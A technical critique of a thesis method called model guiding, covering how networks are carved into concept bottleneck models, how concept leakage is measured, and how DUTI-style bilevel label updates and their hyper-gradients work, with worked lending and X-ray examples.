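Adebayo warns that poor labels or importances in the audit set will harm the updated network, but does not test how much. The structure of the update suggests that even a few careless labels could do a lot of harm. The update adds the average loss over the training examples to the average loss over the audit examples. With 12,282 training X-rays and 150 audit X-rays, one audit label given with full confidence has about 82 times the weight of one training label. With 25 audit X-rays, the ratio is about 490. This weighting is also how a small audit set can correct a large network.

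An expert's random slips may partly cancel out across the audit set, but a mistaken belief will not, because the expert will apply it to every example. If a nurse wrongly thinks that insulin is irrelevant to diabetes, all 150 examples will contain that error, probably with high confidence scores.

Bhattacharya and colleagues warn in the 2025 study that changes made by experts can introduce bias or overfitting. They recommend that several healthcare experts approve changes together, with AI specialists involved and a way to undo changes that go wrong. For model guiding, two or three experts could annotate the same examples independently, then discuss any disagreements. Three experts annotating 150 X-rays each would produce 450 annotations, far fewer than the 12,282 labels in the bone-age training set.

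## How is a trained network expressed in the expert's concepts?

The loan officer scores income, assets, credit score and education, but the network has no number that stands for any of them. Just before its output, it summarises each credit report as a long list of numbers. Training determines what each number responds to, which may be a mixture of income, postcode and wording. ResNet-50, the image network in the thesis's experiments, has 2,048 such numbers for each picture. An expert can't say how much the 1,307th number should count, and an algorithm can't compare its weight with the expert's score for income. Adebayo describes the concept library as a common code between the expert and the algorithm. In a step the thesis calls carving, he converts the network so that its output depends only on the concepts in the library.

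### Concept bottleneck models

Carving turns the network into a concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on each named concept and then computes its output from those scores alone. This second step is usually linear. The carved lending network would turn a credit report into four scores and take their weighted sum, with the four weights serving as its feature importances.

The original method, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), requires concept labels for every training example. Adebayo avoids this by using the method from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022), which converts a trained network into a concept bottleneck model using a much smaller annotated set. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to perform about as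 well.

A network that never had to learn a concept may not represent it cleanly. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, concept values read out of finished networks had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for values from networks trained with a bottleneck.

### Carving in four steps

In the original network, an encoder g turns the input x into an embedding g(x), a list of internal numbers, and a final linear layer turns the embedding into the output. Carving keeps the encoder and replaces the final layer.

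1. The developer collects examples of each concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, such as a striped wing, this means examples with and without it. For a quantity such as income, the developer uses the values that the expert recorded in the audit set.
2. For each concept j, the developer fits a linear model that predicts the concept from the embedding: a classifier for a category, a regression for a quantity. Its weights β_j form a direction that points towards more of the concept, as in TCAV. The d directions, one for each concept in the library, become the rows of the concept matrix B.
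3. The software projects the embedding of every training input onto these directions. The result is the concept vector z, with one score per concept.
4. The software fits a new linear layer that predicts the training labels from the concept vectors. Its weights are θ, a symbol that earlier stood for all of the network's parameters.

In the version by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the score for concept j is

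$$z_j = \frac{g(x)\cdot \beta_j}{\lVert \beta_j \rVert^2}$$

and the output, leaving out a constant, is θ · z. They used 50 pairs of images per concept and added a penalty on the final weights that sets many of them to zero, so that a person has fewer to read. On a skin-lesion task, the largest weights for malignant lesions fell on blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also look for.

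The second step can easily go wrong with a small audit set. If 150 applicants have known incomes and the embedding has 2,048 numbers, many different directions fit those incomes perfectly, and the fitting method determines which one is chosen.

The fourth step uses the original training labels, so the carved network can still learn from wrong labels. It is also a different model from the one the auditor examined, so its weights explain the original network's outputs only to the extent that the two networks agree.

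### A small example

Suppose the embedding has only three numbers and the library has two concepts, income and assets. One applicant's embedding is (4, 2, 1). The income direction is (1, 1, 0) and the assets direction is (0, 1, 2), so

$$z_{\text{income}} = \frac{4+2}{1+1} = 3, \qquad z_{\text{assets}} = \frac{2+2}{1+4} = 0.8$$

These scores are on the network's own scale, not amounts of money. If the final weights are 0.4 for income and 1 for assets, the output is 0.4 × 3 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which corresponds to a credit limit of 2,000.

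Suppose that moving the applicant to another postcode adds (2, −2, 1) to the embedding, making it (6, 0, 2). The scores are still 3 and 0.8, because the postcode's direction is at right angles to both concept directions. The original final layer could have responded to this change, but carving has removed the postcode's effect on the output, even though no one mentioned the postcode.

If the move adds (1, 0, 0) instead, the income score rises to 3.5 and the limit to 2,200. The postcode has raised the limit through the income score, even though the applicant earns no more. This can easily happen because richer people tend to live in certain postcodes, so a regression that predicts income from the embedding will use any information about the postcode that improves the prediction. The officer would see the positive weight on income they requested and have no reason to object.

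### The cost in accuracy

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how much performance networks lose when they can use only the named concepts. They also tested a hybrid version with a residual, a second linear layer that takes the whole embedding as input and corrects the concept layer's output.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
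| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (20 objects in scenes) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, second collection) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The figures are AUROC for skin lesions, mean average precision for COCO-Stuff and accuracy for the rest. The concepts-only networks lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 8 on ISIC, so the researchers are generous in calling them comparable to the originals on everything except CIFAR-100. Still, eight concepts were nearly enough for HAM10000, which suggests that a small concept library can work when specialists already know what matters.

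For CIFAR-100, the researchers suspected that their 170 general visual concepts could not separate such similar classes. Accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.600 when they used a larger set of 527 concepts, which they described in words and located with CLIP's text encoder. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils, so a radiologist would probably still have to supply examples.

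The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy but lets information bypass the concepts. In ten further tests, an object in the training pictures revealed the correct class. For example, every table appeared with a dog, while the test pictures had tables without dogs. Setting the "dog" weight for tables to zero and rescaling the others raised average accuracy from 65.6 to 75.0 percent in the concepts-only networks, but only from 65.7 to 71.3 percent in the hybrids. The researchers suggest that the residual still contained information about the dog. However, when 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, the two versions gained similar amounts, 9.9 and 9.4 points.

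Adebayo's description of carving includes no residual. This makes sense for model guiding, because an expert who scores only named concepts can't control what a residual uses. But without a residual, the model can't recover accuracy lost by leaving out a necessary concept, unless the missing information is available to the model in another form.

### How information leaks into a concept

Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information that the concept itself does not. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict that a person is male. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary tests rarely reveal it.

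Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when a developer fits the concepts before considering the task, as in carving. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with no 4s or 5s. A second network then predicted from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Since neither concept was ever present, it should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. A score for "is a 4" also reflects how much a 7 or a 9 resembles a 4, which helps identify the digit. Carving's final layer is linear, so it would probably extract less from such scores than a second network.

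In another experiment, the label depended equally on three independent concepts, and Mahinpei and colleagues left one out of the model. A classifier given the true values of the other two reached an AUROC of 0.875. The concept bottleneck model, trained on the concepts and the task together, reached 0.999 because its scores for the two remaining concepts both contained information about the missing one. The model also made one of the remaining concepts look more important than it was. This matters for model guiding, which compares the importance of each concept to the model with its importance to the expert.

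With enough concepts, leakage can become almost total. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. As they added more, accuracy approached that of the original network, and published methods with real concepts did about as well as the same number of random directions. They explain this with a simple case in which all embeddings lie in an m-dimensional subspace of the embedding space. Then m or more random projections are almost certain to contain enough information to reconstruct the embedding exactly, so the final layer can do what the original one did.

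A library of four concepts is much safer in this respect than one of 170 because only four numbers reach the final layer, though even one number can encode whether a postcode is rich or poor.

### Measuring leakage

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define a leakage score for each concept. It uses mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy H, the uncertainty at the start:

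$$\mathrm{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_j, y) - I(c_j, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here c_j is the true value of the concept, ĉ_j is the model's score for it, and y is the label. If true income removes 30 percent of the uncertainty about credit limits and the model's income score removes 45 percent, the leakage is 0.15. A similar measure shows how much extra information two concepts contain about each other.

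When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from the library, leakage rose in 14 of 15 kinds of model. It also rose in 7 of 9 when they used a linear final layer for a task that was not linear in the concepts. Both conditions are likely in lending, because four concepts don't cover everything that matters and a lender may value income differently for people with large debts. The tests used models that learned the concepts and the task together, but the researchers also expect leakage in post-hoc methods based on CLIP.

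They recommend testing whether a classifier can predict the label from the true concept values before building anything. If no classifier does this well enough, the library is incomplete. On CUB, removing concepts cut the classifier's accuracy from 100 to 83.6 percent. A developer could run the same test on the concept values and labels in an audit set, although 150 examples would give only a rough answer.

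*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a check that takes less effort. The concept labels are shuffled among the training examples, so that they no longer correspond to the inputs, and the model is retrained. If it still predicts the task well, the concepts cannot be the reason. In the paper's tests, a type of model that takes its concept labels from CLIP leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

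Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the classifier used to compute it. A low score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero only because it predicted the label from the image and ignored its concepts.

### Do the scores measure the named concepts?

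A concept direction can also be wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with computer-generated shapes of known colour and texture. They learned the directions from abstract patterns that looked quite different from the task images. The directions identified concepts correctly 98 percent of the time on the patterns but only 77 percent of the time on the task images. The complete model still classified every task image correctly, because its final layer had adapted to the faulty concept scores. When the researchers replaced that layer with the correct rule for combining concepts, accuracy fell to 21 percent.

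This creates a conflict in model guiding. Some audit examples should come from another domain, such as a second hospital, but concept directions learned from those examples may not suit the training X-rays from the first hospital. Schmalwasser and colleagues check for this by training a classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. The better the classifier does, the less the directions can be trusted. In their tests, this measure correlated with the actual errors at more than 0.9, and it needs no concept labels from the task.

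Random mistakes in the concept labels do less damage than systematic ones. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the directions still identified concepts correctly 98 percent of the time. When the labels came from an object detector with systematic errors, the model's accuracy under the correct rule was barely better than guessing.

In the CUB bird photographs, a concept score can draw on the wrong part of the picture. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the annotators' descriptions of each bird were enough to identify its species only about 37 percent of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70 percent. The descriptions are noisy, with one annotator per picture, so 37 percent is not a strict upper limit. But when the researchers restricted each concept score to a small patch of the picture,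 the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, so much of the extra information had come from elsewhere in the picture. A "wing" score computed from the whole picture could in principle use the water behind the bird.

Even the restricted scores for the wings or tail often depended on the head. The usual training labels encourage this because they give every bird of a species the same concepts, whether or not those concepts are visible. A model can get the concepts right by recognising the species first.

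### Can leakage be reduced, and should it be?

One remedy is to round each score to "present" or "absent" before it reaches the final layer. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50 percent, the level expected when concepts are uninformative about the task. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as a crude way to apply a more general principle, that a score should contain all the information about its concept and nothing else. Rounding doesn't suit quantities such as income, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded scores reveal a lot about the input when there are many of them.

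*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage. Real concept libraries are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes keeping the extra information in a separate part of the model and training the model to predict well when it receives the correct concept values.

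With only 22 bird concepts, a leaking model reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for one designed not to leak. The two models also weighted the concepts similarly, sharing an average of 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. Two non-leaking models that differed only in their random starting points shared an average of 4.45. This is good evidence that a leaking model can still use its named concepts sensibly.

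Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but sets this concern aside because it applies to deep networks in general. The concern matters more for model guiding, because removing shortcuts is one of its main purposes, and a shortcut such as a hospital tag could well survive in the separate part of the model.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the task can be useful if the developer controls it, but that information about one concept should never leak into another. In the lending network, for example, if the income score also reflects education, then education will still affect the limit even if the officer gives it a 0 and the network sets its weight to 0.

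### What carving may repair on its own

Carving can also help by discarding a spurious signal, as in the first postcode example. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that bird classifiers with a bottleneck relied less on misleading backgrounds than standard networks did, although an arbitrary set of concepts won't necessarily have this effect. Those classifiers had the bottleneck from the start, so the benefit may be smaller for a carved network, whose encoder has already learned to use the background.

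An expert who lists only relevant concepts has already done the sorting that a list compiled by software may still need. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a newer conversion method, software extracts the concepts from the network's own embeddings and uses AI models to name them. This should preserve more of what the network uses, including its shortcuts. But in *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which also finds concepts automatically, the researchers had to sort them by hand into those that described a bird and those that did not.

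But according to *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, the remaining concepts may still carry the signal of a concept that was left out. The paper's method therefore scores every training example for the unwanted concept, then gives more weight to examples that break the concept's link with the label, such as a water bird on land. Together with altered copies of some pictures, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26 percent over the original model. The method needs a score for the unwanted concept, which a library of only relevant concepts can't provide.

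Carving could therefore account for part of any improvement credited to model guiding, and the thesis reports no results for networks that were carved but not updated. Carving also affects how guiding detects spurious signals, because Adebayo's algorithm compares the carved network's importances with the updated network's. If carving has already discarded the postcode, the comparison can't identify the applicants whose limits originally depended on it.

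## How does the update change labels and parameters?

Carving leaves the network with one weight per concept, and the audit set records how the expert thinks each concept should count. To bring the weights into line with the audit set, the update proposes new training labels and refits the weights to them. This design comes from DUTI ("debugging using trusted items").

### DUTI

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) presents DUTI, a method for correcting wrong training labels using a few trusted items, which are examples whose labels an expert has verified. There are too few trusted items to train a good model on, so DUTI uses them as evidence about the training labels. It makes the smallest label changes after which a retrained model gets the trusted items right and also predicts the new training labels.

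The toy example for DUTI is about graduates of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, who apply for jobs at a ministry. Each has a score from 0 to 1 for magical heritage and another for education. A fair ministry would hire everyone with an education score of at least 0.5, but the training labels are biased against well-educated applicants from non-magical families, and a model trained on them learns the bias. DUTI flags the suspicious rejections when given two trusted items, which are additional students with the labels a fair ministry would assign. The choice of these students matters. A hired student with top scores for both heritage and education and a rejected one with high heritage and no education would have correct labels but would not expose the bias.

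The search is easiest to follow in an earlier workshop paper. Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu, in *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, consider ordinary least squares, where the best weights for inputs X and labels Y have a formula. Adding a vector of changes Δ to the labels gives the weights

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta + A\Delta, \qquad A = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}$$

so the effect of any relabelling is known without retraining. Finding a small Δ that repairs the wrong predictions then becomes another regression, with a penalty that keeps most entries of Δ at zero. For a deep network there is no such formula, and Cadamuro and colleagues consider retraining it for every candidate change prohibitively expensive.

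DUTI extends the idea to other models by calculating how the refitted weights respond to small label changes. It requires a strongly convex training objective, which has a single lowest point. Deep networks don't have such an objective, but the linear layer that carving adds on top of a network can have one.

### The objective, term by term

Adebayo keeps DUTI's structure and adds a term for feature importances. For a regression task, the update solves

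$$\min_{\delta,\,\theta}\;\; \gamma\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_1}{n} + L(\delta,\theta) + L_{\text{audit}}(\theta) + P(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta=\arg\min_{\beta} L(\delta,\beta)$$

Here L is the training loss on the new labels, L_audit is the loss on the audit set, and P is the penalty for mismatched importances. Each is a mean over examples:

$$L(\delta,\theta)=\underset{i\le n}{\text{mean}}\;\ell(x_i,\,y_i+\delta_i;\,\theta)$$

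$$L_{\text{audit}}(\theta)=\underset{i\le m}{\text{mean}}\;c_i\,\ell(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{y}_i;\theta)$$

$$P(\theta)=\underset{i\le m}{\text{mean}}\;\lVert\theta\odot\tilde{a}_i-\tilde{a}_i\odot s_i\rVert_1$$

The training set has n examples, the audit set has m, and a tilde marks the audit data. The label perturbation δ_i is the proposed change to training label i. The sign ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The problem is bilevel because the constraint on θ is itself a minimisation.

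The first term penalises changes to the labels, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Summing absolute values favours a few large changes over many small ones, which suits a training set with some badly wrong labels.

The second term is the training loss on the new labels. It favours labels the model can fit, so a correction can spread beyond the points closest to the trusted items. In one test, Zhang and colleagues took 100 points on a noisy sine curve, turned one peak upside down, and supplied three trusted points near one side of it. DUTI flagged points throughout the peak, and its proposed labels closely followed the original curve.

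The third term penalises wrong predictions on the audit set, weighting each by the expert's confidence c_i. DUTI allows confidence scores above 1, and Zhang and colleagues set them all to 100 in their experiments. In model guiding the maximum is 1, so an expert can weaken an audit label's influence but not strengthen it.

The fourth term is new. For one applicant, θ ⊙ ã lists each concept's contribution to the output, such as income multiplied by its weight. The product ã ⊙ s lists what the contributions would be if each weight equalled the expert's score. The term adds up the differences between the two lists. Adebayo writes it for a single example i, without a sum. Here it is averaged over examples, like the third term.

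The update therefore treats the two requirements of model guiding as penalties and balances them against a penalty for relabelling. If γ is high, the best solution may not meet either requirement. Adebayo does not give a value for γ or a rule for choosing it.

The constraint, or lower level, requires θ to be the weights that training on the new labels would produce. DUTI's version includes a regulariser, a penalty on large weights that helps guarantee a single solution, but the version in the thesis has none. Without one, a classifier may have no best weights, because if the concept scores separate the classes perfectly, larger weights always lower the loss further. The carving method also penalises large weights, to keep the final layer sparse, so refitting without that penalty can change the weights even if every label stays the same.

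### Why the audit set works only through the labels

When the refit has a unique solution, the labels determine the weights completely, so θ can be written as a function r(δ) of the label changes δ. The update can then adjust the weights only by changing labels, even though the formula lists θ among the quantities to choose. If no label changes, the weights are r(0), whatever the expert has entered in the audit set.

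An explanation loss is part of the same objective as the training loss and changes the weights directly, which makes the fit somewhat worse. Model guiding, by contrast, can lower the weight on the postcode only by finding training labels that would have led to a lower weight.

Refitting a carved regression network with squared error gives a unique solution unless one concept's scores are an exact linear combination of the others'. Such an exact combination is very unlikely with four concepts and thousands of training examples.

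### A worked example

Suppose a lender has five past applicants, and the expert has added the postcode to the concept library to give it a score of 0. Income is 1 if high and −1 if low, the postcode is 1 if rich and −1 if poor, and the label is 1 for a high credit limit and −1 for a low one.

| Applicant | Income | Postcode | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
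| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Least squares gives the weights θ = (0, 1), with 0 for income and 1 for the postcode. The model reproduces every label without using income. The two features differ only for the fifth applicant, whose low limit matches the postcode.

The audit set has one example, another applicant with a high income and a poor postcode. The expert says the limit should be high, so the label is 1. The expert also enters importances of 1 for income and 0 for the postcode, with full confidence. The model predicts −1.

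Now raise the fifth training label by t, from −1 to −1 + t. Refitting gives

$$\theta = \left(\tfrac{t}{2},\; 1-\tfrac{t}{2}\right)$$

These weights reproduce all five labels for any t, so the training loss stays at zero. The model's prediction for the audit applicant is t − 1, so the squared error is (t − 2)². The two weights are each 1 − t/2 away from the expert's scores, which adds 2 − t. For t between 0 and 2, the whole objective is therefore

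$$\gamma\frac{t}{5} + (t-2)^2 + (2-t)$$

With γ = 1, it takes these values:

| t | Weights | Relabelling cost | Audit loss | Importance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best choice is t = 2, which changes the fifth label from −1 to 1 and produces the weights the expert asked for. Changing any of the other four labels as well would not improve the total. Without the importance term, the best choice is t = 1.9, and the weights are almost the same. The audit label accounts for most of the correction in this example, because a model can't give this applicant a high limit while still relying on the postcode. The importance term would matter more if the audit applicants' postcodes all matched their incomes, because their labels would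 then give no information about which feature to use.

The update also depends on γ, the penalty for relabelling. With γ = 10 the update stops at t = 1.5 and weights of (0.75, 0.25), and with γ of 25 or more it changes nothing.

The update has removed a spurious signal by treating a label as wrong. That is reasonable if the fifth applicant's limit was unfairly low. But if the lender set it low because of large debts, and debts aren't in the library, the label is correct. The update still proposes to change it, because the calculation is the same. This could also happen with a hospital tag. If the tag helps to predict pneumonia in correctly labelled X-rays, the update can reduce the tag's weight only by proposing wrong diagnoses for some of them.

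With a thousand copies of each applicant, the update would change a thousand labels out of five thousand. This would look like widespread label error to an expert looking at the results.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can get a trusted item wrong even when every training label is right. This can happen because the model is too simple for the task, because the trusted items come from a region that the training data barely cover, or because the model is so flexible that it has fitted noise. They consider DUTI inappropriate in all three cases, since none of the labels it flags are wrong. The first cause is hard to avoid in model guiding, because a carved network with a short concept library is a very simple model. The second is a risk whenever some audit examples come from another hospital, and including such examples may be the only way to expose reliance on a hospital tag.

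### When the refit is not unique

Without the fifth applicant, income and postcode always agree, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the four remaining labels perfectly. These include (0, 1), which gives income no weight, and (1, 0), which is what the expert wants. Both satisfy the constraint, so the update can set the weights to (1, 0) without changing any labels, and the objective falls to zero.

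Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Learning*, call this the standard optimistic version of a bilevel problem. When several lower-level solutions are equally good, the optimistic version uses the one that is best for the upper-level objective, while the pessimistic version uses the worst. The formula for model guiding is optimistic because it minimises over θ as well as δ.

This would be an ideal use of an expert's judgement, since the expert can separate the two features when the training data cannot. But the method Adebayo describes would not find the answer. It works out how label changes would move the weights, and it belongs to a family of methods that, as Grazzi and colleagues explain, assume the lower-level problem has a unique solution. With these four applicants, relabelling changes both weights by the same amount. The audit prediction is the difference between the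 two weights, so no relabelling affects it, and the solver gets no signal from the audit set.

The refit's final weights would depend on its starting weights. Ordinary gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). If it starts from the original weights, (0, 1), it stays there, because those weights already fit the labels perfectly.

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) studies this dependence in models with more parameters than data. It distinguishes cold starts, where each refit begins from the same initial weights, from warm starts, where each refit continues from the current weights. Warm starts take less computation and are widely used, but the weights can retain information from earlier steps. In a toy example, a classifier trained on only two artificial points could learn a wavy boundary that fit a whole dataset, because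 the points moved during training and the classifier retained information about their earlier positions.

A warm-started update of a large model might therefore match the audit set for reasons that don't appear in the final labels. A developer could check for this by retraining from scratch on the proposed labels and seeing whether the correction remains. The problem should be rare when the update refits only a few concept weights.

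### How the solver finds the new labels

With thousands of labels to adjust, a solver can't try out values one at a time as in the table. It uses gradient descent instead, which requires the slope of the upper-level objective, F, with respect to each label change. This slope is called the hyper-gradient, and it has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{d\delta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \delta} + \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

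The gradient of the objective with respect to the label changes δ has two parts. The direct part comes from terms that contain δ, such as the relabelling cost. The indirect part comes from the refit, where a label change moves the weights and the weights change the objective. This part requires ∂r/∂δ, the response of the refitted weights to the labels, which is difficult to compute.

Grosse (2022), in *Bilevel Optimization*, derives it by implicit differentiation. At the lowest point of the training loss L, its slope with respect to the weights is zero. This remains true after any small label change, because the refit moves to the new lowest point. So the total derivative of that slope is also zero:

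$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta} + H\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial\delta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial r}{\partial\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a small label change can move the weights a long way.

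For the fifth label in the worked example,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\delta_5\,\partial\theta} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial\delta_5} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

By the formula for θ, raising the label by 1 moves half a unit of weight from the postcode to income. At the start, with γ = 1, the audit loss and the importance term together have slope (−5, 5) with respect to the weights. Multiplying this slope by the response of the weights to the label gives −5, and the relabelling cost adds 0.2. The resulting hyper-gradient of −4.8 is negative, so the solver raises the label.

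Influence functions, the training-point ranking method discussed earlier, use the same response formula. Zhang and colleagues describe them as a first-order approximation to a simplified DUTI. Influence functions measure how quickly changing each label from its original value would reduce the loss on the trusted items. Here the slope is −4 for the fifth label and 0 for the other four, so they would also single out the fifth label, but the slopes don't show how far to raise it.

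The Hessian H of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, too many to store. Adebayo therefore solves the linear equations with an iterative method such as conjugate gradients, which improves a guess step by step, instead of inverting H directly. Each step requires only the product of H with a vector, which standard software can compute without writing out H.

The alternative is unrolling, where the software records all the steps of the refit and differentiates backwards through them. Grosse notes that unrolling needs much more memory but is simple to program and still makes sense if the refit stops early. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) presents a tool, recommended in the thesis, that lets developers avoid deriving the formulas by hand. The user writes the condition for an optimum in Python, and the software does the differentiation.

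Both approaches must refit after every label update, which made DUTI slow. Zhang and colleagues report that it could handle training sets in the thousands and that one iteration on a large dataset could take minutes. Carving should be much faster, because refitting a handful of concept weights takes far less computation than retraining a network, and the Hessian for those weights is small enough to invert directly.

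Model guiding seems to need the direct part of the hyper-gradient, although Adebayo writes that this part can usually be set to zero. That holds for many hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, because they affect the loss on held-out data only by changing the weights, as *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) explains. But Grosse notes that the direct part is needed when the upper level penalises its own variable, for example when it penalises a network design for the memory it uses. Model guiding penalises δ in this way, and Zhang and colleagues keep the direct part in DUTI's gradient.

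If the software for the thesis dropped the term containing γ, then γ had no effect on the solution. In the worked example, the update would choose t = 2 even at γ = 25, where the full objective leaves the label unchanged. The update would therefore lack the main idea behind DUTI, which is to keep the number of changed labels small.

### Classification

In a classification task, adding 0.7 to the label "late puberty" makes no sense. Following DUTI, Adebayo lets δ_i stand for the proposed label itself, expressed as a probability for each class. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. In DUTI, the training loss for an example then averages over the k classes:

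$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_{ij}\,\ell(x_i, j;\theta)$$

The size of the change is 1 − δ_{i,y_i}, the probability that the update moves from the original class to other classes. If an X-ray is labeled "pre-puberty" and the update assigns 0.3 to that class and 0.7 to "early/mid puberty", the change is 0.7. DUTI flags an example if its most probable class is no longer the original one, so it would flag this X-ray.

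Adebayo does not explain how the importance term applies to more than two classes. A linear classifier for five age groups normally has five weights per concept, but the expert gives each concept only one score. A closed growth plate should count towards the oldest group and against the youngest, so a single +1 is ambiguous. With two classes, one score is enough as long as the expert knows which class counts as positive.

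### From the update to the expert's list

Algorithm 1 in the thesis combines the steps. It takes as input the network, the training set, the audit set, two tolerances (τ_nl for label errors and τ_spu for spurious signals), and an inspection budget b, which is the number of examples the expert can check per round.

1. Carve the network, unless it is already a concept bottleneck model. Call its concept weights θ_cbm.
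2. Solve the bilevel problem to get the label perturbations δ and the new weights θ_new.
3. List the training examples with δ_i > τ_nl as probable label errors. The suggested correction is y_i + δ_i.
4. List the training examples whose importances have changed by more than τ_spu as probable cases of a spurious signal.
5. If either list has more than b entries, keep the b with the largest changes. Send both lists to the expert.

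As printed, the third step flags only labels that the update raises. A credit limit that was 5,000 too high would get a δ of −5,000 and stay off the list. The step was presumably meant to use the absolute value of δ. The budget also applies to each list separately, so an expert with time for 50 examples could receive 100.

DUTI starts with a high value of γ, which keeps most labels fixed, and halves γ repeatedly until it has flagged more examples than the budget b. Examples flagged earlier rank higher. This avoids choosing γ in advance, but it requires solving the problem several times.

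A more serious difficulty is that the expert inspects the proposed labels only after the update has fitted the new weights to them, and the algorithm doesn't specify what to do if the expert rejects one. In the worked example, the weights (1, 0) depend entirely on the fifth label being wrong. If the loan officer checks the file and decides the original label was right, restoring it and refitting brings back (0, 1), and the model relies on the postcode again.

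The test for spurious signals in the fourth step is

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{cbm}}\odot z_i-\theta_{\text{new}}\odot z_i\rVert_1 = \sum_{j}\left|\theta_{\text{cbm},j}-\theta_{\text{new},j}\right|\,\left|z_{ij}\right| > \tau_{\text{spu}}$$

where z_ij is the score of training example i on concept j. The change in weights is the same for every example, so examples differ only in the size of their concept scores. In the worked example, both weights change by 1 and every concept score is 1 or −1. All five applicants therefore get a score of 2, and the algorithm flags either all of them or none. It can't single out the fifth applicant, the only one for whom following the postcode instead of income made a difference.

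The test can work when a concept's score is close to zero on inputs that lack the concept. If the weight on a hospital tag has fallen, tagged X-rays will correctly get high scores and untagged ones low scores. This requires the concept library to include the tag or something closely related to it. With quantities such as income and assets, the test mostly picks out people with extreme values.

### What the importance term asks of the weights

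The importance term has problems of its own. Its part for concept j can be written as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\tilde{a}_{ij}\right|\,\left|\theta_j-s_{ij}\right|$$

The same weight θ_j applies to every audit example, so the value that minimises this sum is the weighted median of the scores s_ij, where each example counts in proportion to the size of its concept value. Suppose five applicants have the same level of education, and the officer scores education as 1 for three of them and 0 for the other two. The sum is smallest when the weight is 1, so the two zeros have no effect. If the officer changes one of the 1s to a 0, the minimising weight drops to 0.

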